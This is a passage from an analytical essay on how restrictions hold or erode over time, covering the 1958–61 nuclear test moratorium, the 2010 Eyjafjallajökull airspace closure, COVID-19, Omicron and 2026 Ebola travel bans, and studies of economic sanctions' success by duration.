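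The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but not a moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official history by a scientist who helped run the American tests. Soviet tests continued until 3 November. Four days later, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". The suspension therefore rested on separate announcements, with no inspectors and no agreed definition of a test.

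On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American commitment would end two days later. The United States would then be free to resume testing, though it would announce any tests in advance. Most of the embargoes described so far stayed formally in place long after they had stopped restricting much. In this case, none of the three countries tested again until twenty months after the formal American commitment lapsed.

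### French tests and very small American ones

France had not joined the moratorium, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara in February 1960. In March 1961 the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States and Britain of dragging out the talks so that their ally could keep testing. After the fourth French test, in April, he said that further French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own. Four tests by a new nuclear power could hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers, but they gave Moscow a grievance that the United States and Britain could not remove.

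Meanwhile, the United States was conducting experiments near the limit of what a moratorium could allow. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, explain that in June 1959 designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found that several warheads, some already in service, might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. Designers normally settled such questions with a nuclear test, but Los Alamos proposed instead to detonate the explosive around a much smaller amount of plutonium or uranium. The first experiment in a series would use too little for any chain reaction, and later ones would add a little more each time until a weak reaction began.

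Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments from January 1960, and its rival, Livermore, did a smaller number in Nevada. The rules limited the nuclear energy released to the equivalent of one pound of high explosive, and the strongest Los Alamos experiment reached four tenths of a pound. Eisenhower approved the programme, and officials in Washington told the laboratory that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Officials prepared an announcement in case they needed one, but few people outside Los Alamos noticed the experiments until the president's former science adviser published a memoir in 1976.

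Eisenhower said in a December 1959 statement that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. This was accurate, but the Soviet government could not have learned from it that some of the experiments involved nuclear chain reactions. The United States had in effect exempted itself without telling the other parties. It had a good case for the exemption, since the experiments made weapons safer and, according to Thorn and Westervelt, could contribute almost nothing to new designs. But the exemption later grew. During negotiations over a complete test ban in the late 1970s, the Carter administration decided that the ban should allow experiments of up to 100 pounds.

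### Preparing to resume

In early 1959 the US Air Force told its test units to do nothing that would reduce their ability to test immediately after a moratorium, according to the 4950th Test Group's *Readiness Report, 1 April 1959* (1959). Even so, the United States dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and many of the specialists moved to other work. The task force that had run the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961.

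By then American officials had quietly begun to prepare for underground tests. They charged the drilling and tunnelling to a research programme on detecting earthquakes and explosions. Ogle quotes one of them warning that any disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith.

Neither side knew whether the other was cheating. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked his American counterpart, Dean Rusk, whether he thought the Soviet Union was testing in secret. Rusk replied that it was difficult to know and not easy to prove a negative. In August a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that secret Soviet tests were feasible but that it had no evidence of whether any had taken place. Kennedy asked the panel's members whether they would resume underground testing if the Soviet Union had been honest and would respond by testing in the atmosphere. The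 chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, and the head of Los Alamos said no, while John Foster of Livermore said yes.

Kennedy decided to wait, but that month he wrote to the British prime minister that he had little hope of waiting much beyond the end of the year. American intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had expected him to resume testing first and take the blame. The wish to avoid blame may have kept the moratorium in place longer than any confidence that the other side was complying.

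### The tests of September 1961

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a special meeting at the Kremlin that he had decided to resume testing, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected openly. On 28 August, the day the United States presented new proposals in Geneva, the Soviet Union warned aircraft to keep out of an area over Siberia. It announced the decision by radio two days later, American time. The first explosion came 49 hours after the broadcast, according to Time's *Russia*.

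The Soviet Union set off 45 weapons in 65 days, which would have been impossible without long preparation. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest bomb any country has exploded. An article by two Russians in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994) gives its yield as 50 megatons, while the foreword to Ogle's history gives 63.

Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September. By that weekend the Soviet Union had carried out eleven tests, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until the spring of 1962, partly because Kennedy hesitated and partly because it had to rebuild its test organisation in the Pacific. By then a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had moved ahead in some, according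 to Time's *The Atom*.

A party that breaks an agreement keeps its advantage until the other responds, so a slow response has the same effect as slow detection. The basic repeated game includes only the delay in detecting a breach, which was almost zero in this case. With the earlier payoffs of 10, 15 and 5, a seven-month delay in responding raises the monthly discount factor required for cooperation from 0.50 to about 0.91. The quick American underground tests would have reduced the Soviet advantage somewhat, but not as much as a full atmospheric series.

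### Inspection, Berlin or the generals?

Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the Soviet decision to the deadlock in Geneva over international inspection of underground explosions. The United States wanted up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Burr and Montford emphasise pressure from the Soviet military and note that the moratorium collapsed during a crisis over West Berlin, where East Germany had closed the border on 13 August.

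The American *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961), written in the first week of the tests, combined the last two explanations. According to the estimate, Soviet weapons designers had growing technical reasons to test, probably most urgently for missile defence, and Western firmness over Berlin almost certainly influenced the timing.

Khrushchev's stated reasons for resuming nuclear tests varied with his audience. He told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that France had kept testing, that Western inspection amounted to espionage, and that the Soviet Union had conducted fewer tests than its rivals, according to Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). Two days later he said publicly that he had resumed testing only because the West was threatening war over Germany,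 according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*.

American intelligence believed that work at the Soviet test sites had been under way for many months before the decision, so the Berlin border crisis of August cannot have started it. This does not prove that Khrushchev had always meant to break the moratorium, because the United States was also preparing for tests it had not yet decided to hold. There was no treaty by 1961 because the negotiating governments disagreed over inspection. Khrushchev probably wanted to test because his military demanded it, and the Berlin crisis was probably why he stopped waiting for Kennedy to test first.

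### What the 1963 treaty kept

In September 1961 Khrushchev rejected a ban limited to the atmosphere, and negotiators went back to arguing about inspections. By early 1963 Kennedy would consider five or six inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but still allowed underground tests.

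The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could watch for the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. Some banned tests might still have gone undetected. In 1961 members of an American panel had thought that a country could hide tests at high altitude, as well as underground, if it took enough trouble.

The treaty did not bind France or China, and both later tested in the atmosphere. It also made underground testing routine for the superpowers, so it did little to slow their weapons development. Kennedy had said of the Soviet preparations that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault". The American military chiefs set conditions for supporting the treaty, and the United States committed to staying ready to test in the prohibited environments.

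### Six days without flights

When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to emit large plumes of ash on 14 April 2010, the international guidance for aircraft was to avoid ash at any concentration. *A history of ash and aviation*, by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains that aircraft elsewhere could usually fly around a cloud. This one covered much of Europe. More than 20 countries closed their airspace, shutting about 300 airports, according to FlightGlobal.

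The table gives daily flights in Europe and the change from the same day a week earlier. The figures for 14 to 17 April come from CAPA's *EUROCONTROL* (2010) and the one for 18 April from AVweb's *Icelandic Volcano’s Ash Cloud Impact, By The Numbers*. The figure for 19 April is normal traffic minus the cancellations estimated in IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull’s Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010).

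| April 2010 | Flights | Change | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | 28,087 | +1% | The eruption grows stronger |
| Thursday 15 | 20,842 | −27% | Ash reaches Scotland; British controllers stop clearing flights |
| Friday 16 | 11,659 | −59% | The CAA asks almost 100 organisations whether slightly denser ash would be safe |
| Saturday 17 | 4,886 | −78% | An operator in Cornwall finds ash on an aircraft |
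| Sunday 18 | 5,204 | −79% | British Airways makes a test flight |
| Monday 19 | about 9,000 | −68% | European ministers agree to divide airspace into three zones |
| Tuesday 20 | no figure | | Britain adopts a limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre and reopens at 22:00 |

IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated that airlines were losing $200 million a day in revenue at the start of the closure and $400 million a day by the Monday. It put total lost revenue at $1.7 billion, from more than 100,000 cancelled flights. The airlines' net loss of income was smaller because grounded aircraft burned no fuel and some passengers travelled later, but airlines also had to pay for stranded passengers' hotels.

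Test flights throughout the weekend kept finding ash contamination, and flight data that experts examined on Monday showed it at low levels. Engine manufacturers had asked for more data before they would accept any limit above zero, and on Monday they still did not agree to one. The CAA set a limit anyway on Tuesday and required engines and airframes to be inspected between flights. Nine manufacturers publicly supported the limit.

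### Did the cost change the rule?

The timing suggests that it did, at least in part. The CAA began looking for a less strict rule on the second day of the closure, and regulators replaced the zero-ash limit within a week. Some airspace at the edges reopened because the ash dispersed, but the British decision depended on how much ash an engine could tolerate. Nobody had needed to answer that question while aircraft could fly around the ash at little cost. The new limit may therefore have had a better basis than the old one, even though regulators adopted it under pressure.

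It also continued to ground aircraft. Ash above the limit closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland between 3 and 5 May, and closures in south-east England and the Netherlands on 17 May caused about 1,000 cancellations, according to CAPA. When another Icelandic volcano erupted in May 2011, the authorities cancelled far fewer flights, though Lekic (2011), in *Eurocontrol*, still counted hundreds of cancellations over Britain. Airlines that wanted to fly through medium or high concentrations of ash now had to show that they could do so safely. Like the cap on North Korea's oil imports, the limit also depended on estimates of quantity, which in Britain came from the weather service's forecasts.

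Airlines could hardly cheat during the closure, because a scheduled flight needs clearance from air traffic control. They had to persuade the regulators, who then relaxed the rule for everyone at once. The airlines could also put a figure on each day's losses, whereas experts disagreed about whether the test moratorium would leave a country weaker in the future. This may be one reason the moratorium lasted so much longer, even though weapons laboratories pressed for tests throughout.

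Resuming flights gave no country a military advantage, so regulators could close airspace again when the ash returned less than two weeks later. After the Soviet tests of 1961, the nuclear powers took almost two years to agree on a ban, which covered only some of the kinds of testing they had stopped in 1958.

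## COVID-19 and Omicron travel bans

Regulators in 2010 could close airspace and wait for the ash to drift away, but a travel ban loses most of its value once a few infected people are in, because the virus then multiplies inside the border. Governments learned this twice during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 they barred travellers from China, where the disease had appeared, and in late 2021 many barred travellers from southern Africa, where scientists had found the Omicron variant.

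These bans resemble embargoes because the targeted country did not consent. But most governments imposed them separately, to keep out a virus rather than to change another state's policy.

### How much time a ban buys

The bans were mainly meant to delay the virus so that hospitals and laboratories could prepare. Suppose infections abroad double every three days, and the number of infected arrivals doubles with them. A ban that stops 90 percent of those arrivals leaves a tenth as many on any given date. Growing tenfold takes log₂10 doublings, or about 3.3, so after ten days as many infected people are arriving as on the day before the ban. In general,

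delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / leaked share).

| Infected arrivals stopped | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if they double every 6 days | Scalia Tomba and Wallinga's influenza model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 days | 4 days | no figure |
| 90% | 10 days | 20 days | 11.5 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 40 days | 23 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 60 days | 35 days |

The last column comes from *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014), a review of 23 studies. An oil embargo that leaked 10 percent would be very successful, but a travel ban that leaks 10 percent delays an outbreak by only a week and a half. Each additional week and a half requires cutting the leaked share by another nine tenths.

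Reduced air travel had done little to slow the influenza pandemic of 2009. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, simulated its spread from Mexico using data on flights and commuting. Air travel to and from Mexico fell by about 40 percent, which delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90 percent cut would have delayed it by about two weeks, which is long enough to improve surveillance but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

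### Wuhan and the first closures

China cut off travel from Wuhan, the city where the outbreak began, on 23 January 2020. In *The effect of travel restrictions*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated the impact with a version of the same model, which divides the world into more than 3,200 areas around major airports. They adjusted it to match the cases other countries had detected, which implied that infections were doubling every 4.2 days. They then ran it with and without the restrictions.

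Within China, the Wuhan restrictions delayed the epidemic by only three to five days, because infected people had already reached other cities. In *An investigation of transmission control measures*, Tian and colleagues count 262 cities that the virus reached within 28 days. The effect abroad was larger, since about 86 percent of exported cases had come from Wuhan, and in early February the restrictions reduced cases reaching other countries by 77 percent. But Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen soon became the main sources, and in the model, exports grew again after two to three weeks.

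Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated what other countries' restrictions could add. If travel to and from mainland China fell by 90 percent and nothing else changed, other countries would still detect 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. A 40 percent cut in travel, combined with measures that reduced transmission by a quarter, lowered the figure to 26. The weaker ban did better because slower transmission lengthens the doubling time and, under the formula, the delay grows in proportion.

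Later work mostly confirmed the size of the early effect. A review of reviews, *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reports an estimate that the measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province prevented 70 to 80 percent of exported cases in the following weeks. All but one of the studies behind that estimate used models, so they may share assumptions. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* used cases confirmed outside China instead. It found a 70.4 percent reduction in exported cases between 28 January and 7 February, or 226 cases, with a range of 86 to 449. For Japan, however, the median delay to a major epidemic was only two days.

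Australia may have gained more. Liebig, Najeebullah and colleagues estimated in *Should international borders re-open?* (2021) that its bans reduced imported cases by about 88 percent between January and June 2020. A study summarised in *Describing, modelling and forecasting the spatial and temporal spread of COVID-19* (2021) suggests that the first ban delayed widespread transmission by four weeks. That estimate looks high. If the first ban also reduced imported cases by about 88 percent, the formula gives a delay of 13 days at Chinazzi and colleagues' doubling time. Slower spread or luck would have to account for the rest of the four weeks.

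By 2 February 2020, ten days after China cut off Wuhan, 34 countries had banned air travel with China, according to *New Phylogenetic Models Incorporating Interval-Specific Dispersal Dynamics Improve Inference of Disease Spread*. The virus's spread between regions slowed at about that time, although the Wuhan restrictions may partly explain the slowdown. By 20 April, nearly every country had restricted travel in some way, according to UN figures in *Quantitatively evaluate the impact of domestic aviation control measures*.

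Reopening was much less uniform. Many European countries let some foreign visitors back in that summer, while Rwanda kept its land borders closed for almost 20 months. *Spatio-temporal dynamic of the COVID-19 epidemic and the impact of imported cases* found that imported infections had a negligible effect on Rwanda's epidemic, and recommended reopening.

### Omicron arrives before the ban

By November 2021 laboratories were sequencing large numbers of virus samples, so researchers could later reconstruct when Omicron had crossed each border. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023) compared 115,622 Omicron genomes, 48,748 of them from England. Most of the dates below come from this study.

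| 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–18 November | Omicron first enters England, by later estimate |
| 12–14 November | Players catch Omicron at a water polo tournament in Brno, Czechia |
| 15 November | A private South African laboratory notices an unusual pattern in test results |
| 24 November | South Africa reports the new variant |
| 26 November | The World Health Organization (WHO) names it a variant of concern; British travel restrictions begin |
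| 27 November | England confirms its first case |
| 29 November | An American ban on travellers from eight southern African countries begins |
| 8 December | The British government announces new restrictions within England |
| 15 December | Britain lifts its travel restrictions, which by then covered 11 African countries |
| 31 December | The United States lifts its ban |

Belgian and Swiss investigators traced early infections in their countries to the Brno tournament and found three infected German players. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* reports that the virus samples showed no direct link to South African infections. Omicron was already circulating in the countries involved, and had begun to spread in Europe several weeks before South Africa identified it.

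Tsui and colleagues found at least 6,455 separate introductions into England. About 70 percent led to no detected further transmission, while the eight largest chains of infection accounted for more than 60 percent of the English genomes. Six of those eight began before the ban. Three may have begun before the first laboratory signal on 15 November, so even a ban imposed that day might have missed those three.

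Early arrivals matter so much because infections grow exponentially. With a doubling time of three days, a chain of transmission that starts 15 days before another is 32 times as large. The 399 introductions that came before Britain lifted its restrictions made up 6 percent of the total but caused about 80 percent of the infections reported by the end of January. Only 29 of those 399 preceded the ban. The study was not designed to measure how many infections the ban prevented, and the ban may have kept out some chains that would have grown large.

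*Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* found a similar pattern in Iraq, where the earlier Delta variant arrived three months before the country banned travel from India. Countries in the region were sequencing less than 1 percent of their cases, so they had little chance of noticing a new variant in time. The detection lags in previous sections lasted months or years, but a lag of about three weeks was enough to defeat the British ban.

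### Exemptions, other routes and loss of purpose

Most travel bans let citizens and residents come home. Canada's March 2020 ban, for example, applied to foreign nationals. According to earlier research cited in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, the ban reduced the number of infections entering the country but did not stop new strains from starting the second wave. That research does not show how many of those strains arrived with returning Canadians.

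Under the formula, exempting returning nationals can greatly shorten the delay a ban achieves. If they carry 30 percent of the infections that would have arrived, and the ban stops everyone else, it delays the outbreak by about five days at a three-day doubling time. If the government also quarantines them and catches 90 percent of their infections, the share that gets through falls to 3 percent and the delay rises to about 15 days. Quarantine therefore adds about 10 days, more than the ban achieves alone, without refusing anyone entry to their own country. In May 2021, Australia briefly barred even its own citizens if they had recently been in India.

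Another weakness is that travellers can come through states that have no ban. Governments can close part of this gap by asking where a passenger has been, rather than where the flight took off. During an Ebola outbreak in 2026, the United Arab Emirates turned away anyone who had been in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to Pulse Uganda's *UAE finally lifts Ebola travel restrictions on Ugandans after four months* (2026).

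Such a rule does not stop people who catch the virus in a third country, which was the larger problem with Omicron. In late November and early December, while travel from South Africa was restricted, the main sources of infections in England shifted to other countries, many with far more flights to England. Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion*, estimate that South Africa accounted for no more than 1 to 2 percent of Omicron's international spread. The variant reached more than 80 countries within 100 days of its emergence.

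These countries passed on the virus because they were well connected. They did not profit from it, as the conduit states had profited from Iranian gold or Rhodesian chrome. In one influenza model that Mateus and colleagues review, a 95 percent restriction on air travel delayed a pandemic starting in Hong Kong by about two weeks and did not delay one starting in London. Closing only one kind of route also achieves little. In a model of Hong Kong, stopping 99 percent of air travel delayed the epidemic's peak by up to two weeks, while stopping 99 percent of air, land and sea travel delayed it by about three months.

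Britain lifted its ban after 19 days for a different reason. By mid-December about 6 percent of Londoners were infected, so a few more infected passengers made little difference. The ban no longer protected Britain, and lifting it was not a defection. The American ban lasted until the end of December, although Omicron was already spreading locally in New York early that month. Rwanda's land borders stayed closed long after imported cases had stopped mattering much. A government can easily keep a restriction that no longer serves its purpose when much of the harm falls on foreigners. This may be why these closures outlasted the airspace closure of 2010, when European airlines were losing money every day.

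How quickly a travel ban stops being useful depends on whether the disease can sustain its own spread in the country imposing the ban. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) simulated a complete halt to travel at different times after an outbreak began abroad. When each infected person passed the disease to no more than one other on average, even a fairly late halt prevented a large fraction of cases, though few would have occurred without it.

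### Staying closed for two years or more

Australia, New Zealand and China closed their borders to most foreigners in March 2020. Australia reopened to vaccinated visitors after 23 months, and New Zealand reopened to visitors from all countries after 28 months. China ended compulsory quarantine for arrivals after 33 months.

The three countries' bans lasted because they continued to serve a purpose. All three used lockdowns, testing and quarantine to stamp out local outbreaks, so for long periods almost any new infection had to come from abroad. They also limited the usual exemption for returning citizens, who had to spend weeks in quarantine, and shortages of rooms or flights kept many waiting.

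The Delta variant began spreading in Sydney and Auckland in mid-2021, and neither city's lockdown eliminated it. By then vaccines had made infection much less dangerous. Australia and New Zealand gave up on elimination and reopened in stages as most of their adults were vaccinated. China tried to suppress Omicron through 2022 with increasingly costly lockdowns. After protests that November, it dropped most domestic controls in December. The virus was already spreading across the country when China ended quarantine for arrivals in January 2023.

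In all three cases, border controls ended after efforts to control the virus at home failed or became too expensive. Neither a neighbour's cheating nor a growing list of exemptions ended the closures.

### Did the bans punish honest reporting?

South Africa's government complained, with good reason, that other countries were punishing it for detecting Omicron quickly. When Britain announced its restrictions, laboratories in only four countries had shared Omicron genomes, although the variant was already spreading in Europe. The bans covered several of South Africa's neighbours, whether or not they had found a case, but spared European countries that had the variant and had not yet detected it.

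A government that expects such treatment has a reason to delay its next report, unless others compensate it for lost trade and tourism. The 2026 Ebola outbreak is a partial test of whether governments do delay. Uganda announced in May that the virus had spread from the neighbouring DRC. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that at least 15 countries restricted travel from Uganda at some point, even though WHO's director-general said it was reporting transparently. In July, Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, asked the United States to remove Uganda from its entry ban, arguing that countries that report early deserve recognition, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026).

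Uganda declared its outbreak over on 28 July. The United Arab Emirates kept its restrictions until 26 September, lifting them after talks between the two governments and calls in Uganda to ban the airline Emirates. Qatar had also lifted its restrictions by late November, when Africa CDC welcomed the decision. In October the United States extended its measures against Uganda by 30 days, according to *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (2026). American health officials acknowledged that Uganda had contained its outbreak but worried about people crossing from the DRC, citing a patient who had travelled from there through Uganda to Kenya. Uganda was now under restrictions as a possible conduit because of its location, which honest reporting could not change.

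Governments still reported outbreaks despite the risk of travel bans. Uganda announced its Ebola cases after seeing the bans imposed on South Africa. Kenya had seen how Uganda was treated over the summer, and it announced its first Ebola case on 6 October, the day after the patient died. The United States did not include Kenya when it extended its restrictions. These announcements are weak evidence against a deterrent effect, because an outbreak that a government successfully hides is missing from the record, and Ebola is harder to hide than a new variant of a common virus. Outbreaks are also harder to hide when infected people travel. Hong Kong found Omicron in a traveller from South Africa in the same month that South Africa found the variant.

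### The amended health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which WHO members adopt jointly, require states to report outbreaks that could spread across borders. Amendments to the regulations, drafted after the pandemic, took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) says the regulations cover 196 states. According to PINA, a Pacific news service, the amendments formally defined a "pandemic emergency", required each state to designate a national authority for the regulations, and widened the preparations expected of governments. None of these changes limits a state's power to close its borders.

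The amendments automatically became binding on every state that did not object by 19 July 2025. The separate Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, binds no state until enough have ratified it. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, notes that the United States and a few others rejected the amendments, mostly citing national sovereignty, and calls this misguided.

The Ebola outbreak came eight months after the amendments took effect. In May 2026, the United States, Canada and Mexico, which were about to host the football World Cup, announced coordinated measures while acknowledging that the risk to their own countries was low. Canada stopped processing applications from three African countries for 90 days. The Canadian Press' *WHO calls for travel restrictions on Ebola-affected countries to be lifted* (2026) reports that WHO asked governments to lift blanket restrictions,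 which it said were disrupting supply chains and hindering the response, but that Canada kept its measures. The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026) reports that the United States meanwhile urged European governments to adopt restrictions too.

In the models, a tight and early ban can delay a disease, and the delay is longer when the disease spreads slowly, so WHO weakened its argument by saying that such restrictions "have no basis in science". The better objection is that bans could prevent few infections in countries able to trace and isolate Ebola cases, while the affected countries needed supplies and staff to stop the outbreak at its source.

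## What studies of many sanctions find about time

The Omicron travel bans lost most of their value within weeks, while Rhodesia held out under sanctions for fourteen years. Single cases cannot show whether time usually favours the states imposing a restriction or their target, so since the 1980s researchers have compiled lists of hundreds of sanctions. These lists record whether the target gave in, but not how much trade evaded the sanctions. They also cover much more than trade embargoes. About 80 percent of the sanctions in force in 2023 did not restrict trade directly, according to *Economic Sanctions*, a review of recent research (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024).

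### How three datasets count success

The oldest of the three main datasets, HSE, dates from 1985 and is named after Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. It scores each sanction from 1 to 4 for how far the target changed its policy, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanction contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*), so a successful sanction must score at least 3 on both scales. If a target gives in completely (4) but the sanction made no real difference (2), the product is 8 and the case is a failure. Researchers who disagree about why apartheid ended would therefore score the same sanctions differently.

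The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES) also includes sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. The Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB) is the largest of the three and incorporates cases from the other two. Its compilers use public documents and announcements by the sanctioning governments to decide whether a sanction ended in success, partial success, a settlement or failure. They do not rate how much the sanction contributed to that outcome, so a government that wants to drop an old sanction can make it look more successful by declaring victory.

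| Dataset | What it covers | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 172 sanctions since the Second World War, in CEPR's count | about a third before 1990, 40% afterwards |
| TIES | threats as well as imposed sanctions | over half |
| GSDB | 1,547 sanctions, 1950–2023 | about 40% of those meant to defend human rights |

These rates are more compatible than they look. Suppose senders threaten 100 targets with sanctions and 40 give in at once. The senders impose them on the other 60, and 15 of those give in later. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 25 percent, while one who also counts the threats finds 55 percent.

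The success rate also depends on whether sanctions still in force are counted. Of the 455 human rights cases in the GSDB, about 40 percent ended in at least partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure, while 40 percent have not ended. Counting only the cases that have ended raises the success rate from about 40 percent to about 67 percent.

### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that the damage from sanctions accumulates. At first, a target can rely on stockpiles, foreign currency and the machines it already has. Later, its reserves run down, spare parts become scarce, and the extra it pays for goods each year adds up. If this is right, the sender mainly needs to keep the sanctions in place long enough.

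The other prediction is that the target adapts. INSS's *Economic Maneuvering* describes how governments under sanctions subsidise local substitutes for imports, find new trading partners on worse terms, and bring in banned goods through neighbouring countries. They can also shift the hardship onto groups with no political influence, so the government may feel little pressure even if the country becomes poorer.

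In *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012) built the second prediction into a simple trade model. Suppose free trade is worth 100 a year to the target, and the policy the sender objects to is worth another 30. When a complete embargo begins, the target's factories are still set up to produce exports, so its income falls to 60 for two years. Once firms have switched to making what the country used to import, income rises to 80. Defiance is therefore worth 90 a year for the first two years and 110 a year after that, compared with 100 for giving in.

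With these numbers, a government that values next year's payoff at 0.71 of this year's or more will hold out from the start, while a less patient one gives in immediately. A government that gets through the first two years has no reason to give in afterwards. Giving in also becomes less attractive over time, because once an economy has reorganised, changing it back costs money.

The model leaves out the possibility that the target expects the sender to lose interest. In *Why do sanctions need time to work?*, van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995) allow the target to learn from experience. Suppose a target thinks there is an even chance that the sender is determined never to lift the embargo. If the sender is not that determined, the target expects a 50 percent chance each year that it will lift the embargo. If the embargo is still in place after one year, the target should put the probability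 that the sender is determined at 67 percent. That probability rises to 80 percent after two years and 89 percent after three.

In their model, a sanction that fails at first can work later only if this learning outweighs the adaptation. The target is certain to comply eventually if the damage it can never avoid exceeds what it gains from its policy. In the example above, the permanent damage is 20 a year, so a target whose policy is worth 30 can hold out forever, while one whose policy is worth 15 will give in once it is convinced that the embargo will last.

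Visible leaks can teach the target the opposite lesson, as Iraq's open trade with its neighbours probably taught Saddam Hussein.

### Most successes come early

Dizaji and van Bergeijk grouped the sanctions since 1945 in the HSE data by how long they had lasted, then counted the successes and failures in each group. The last column below shows the yearly success rate calculated from their figures, assuming that a third of all sanctions succeed.

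| Time in force | Share of all successes | Share of all failures | Chance of success for a sanction that gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 41% | 17% | 14% in that year |
| Second year | 14% | 6% | 6% in that year |
| Third year | 9% | 15% | 5% in that year |
| Longer | 37% | 62% | 23% over all later years |

The first two years account for 55 percent of the successes. Some sanctions counted as failures were still in force and might yet have succeeded, so the later figures are a little too pessimistic.

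Most statistical studies find that shorter sanctions are more likely to succeed. Demena and van Bergeijk combined the results of 15 studies of duration and found the same pattern after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. But 84 percent of the estimates came from editions of the HSE dataset, so the studies largely reanalysed the same cases.

Demena and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions need to be quick to be most effective. That does not follow from the correlation between short duration and success, because success itself tends to shorten a sanction. A sender normally lifts a sanction soon after the target gives in, whereas a failing sanction can last for decades. Successful sanctions would be shorter on average even if the passage of time had no effect on the target.

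### Easy targets give in first

The success rate could also fall without any adaptation or leaks, because easy targets tend to give in sooner and leave mostly stubborn ones. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a constant 50 percent chance of giving in each year, and the other half are stubborn, with a constant 5 percent chance. The table shows what would happen to 100 such targets.

| Year | Easy targets left at the start | Stubborn targets left at the start | Share that gives in that year |
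|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 47.5 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 45.1 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 40.7 | 8.2% |

The success rate in this example falls by almost half in two years because the easy targets give in first and drop out, although no sanction weakens. If every sanction grew stronger, raising each target's chance of giving in by a tenth every year, the overall rate would still drop from 27.5 percent to 22.6 and then 17.0.

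CEPR reports that sanctions succeed half the time when trade with the sender is worth at least 10 percent of the target's economy, and fail 80 percent of the time when it is worth less than 2 percent. They are also twice as likely to work against a democracy as against an autocracy.

Selection begins with the threat of sanctions, because targets that give in to it drop out before sanctions are imposed. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, describe the view that sanctions work mainly as threats. If a threat gives each target in the example one earlier chance to give in, 20.5 percent of the remaining targets give in during the first year of actual sanctions, instead of 27.5 percent. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) point out that threats also make it hard to say when to start counting time, because a target can change its behaviour before anyone restricts its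 trade.

The falling rate is still useful for forecasting, because a government that has resisted for five years will probably go on resisting, whether its economy adapted or it was stubborn from the start. But the rate does not show that sanctions grow weaker. To show that, researchers have to track the same embargo over time, as the trade figures for Rhodesia, Iraq and Russia allow, or compare sanctions of the same age.

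### Iran's economy after a loss of oil income

In the second part of their paper, Dizaji and van Bergeijk used yearly data from a single country, Iran, from the 1960s to the 2000s to estimate what happens after a sharp fall in oil and gas income, which they treated as the effect of an oil boycott. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each variable from its own past values and those of the others, so it can trace how a shock to oil income spreads to imports, investment and politics.

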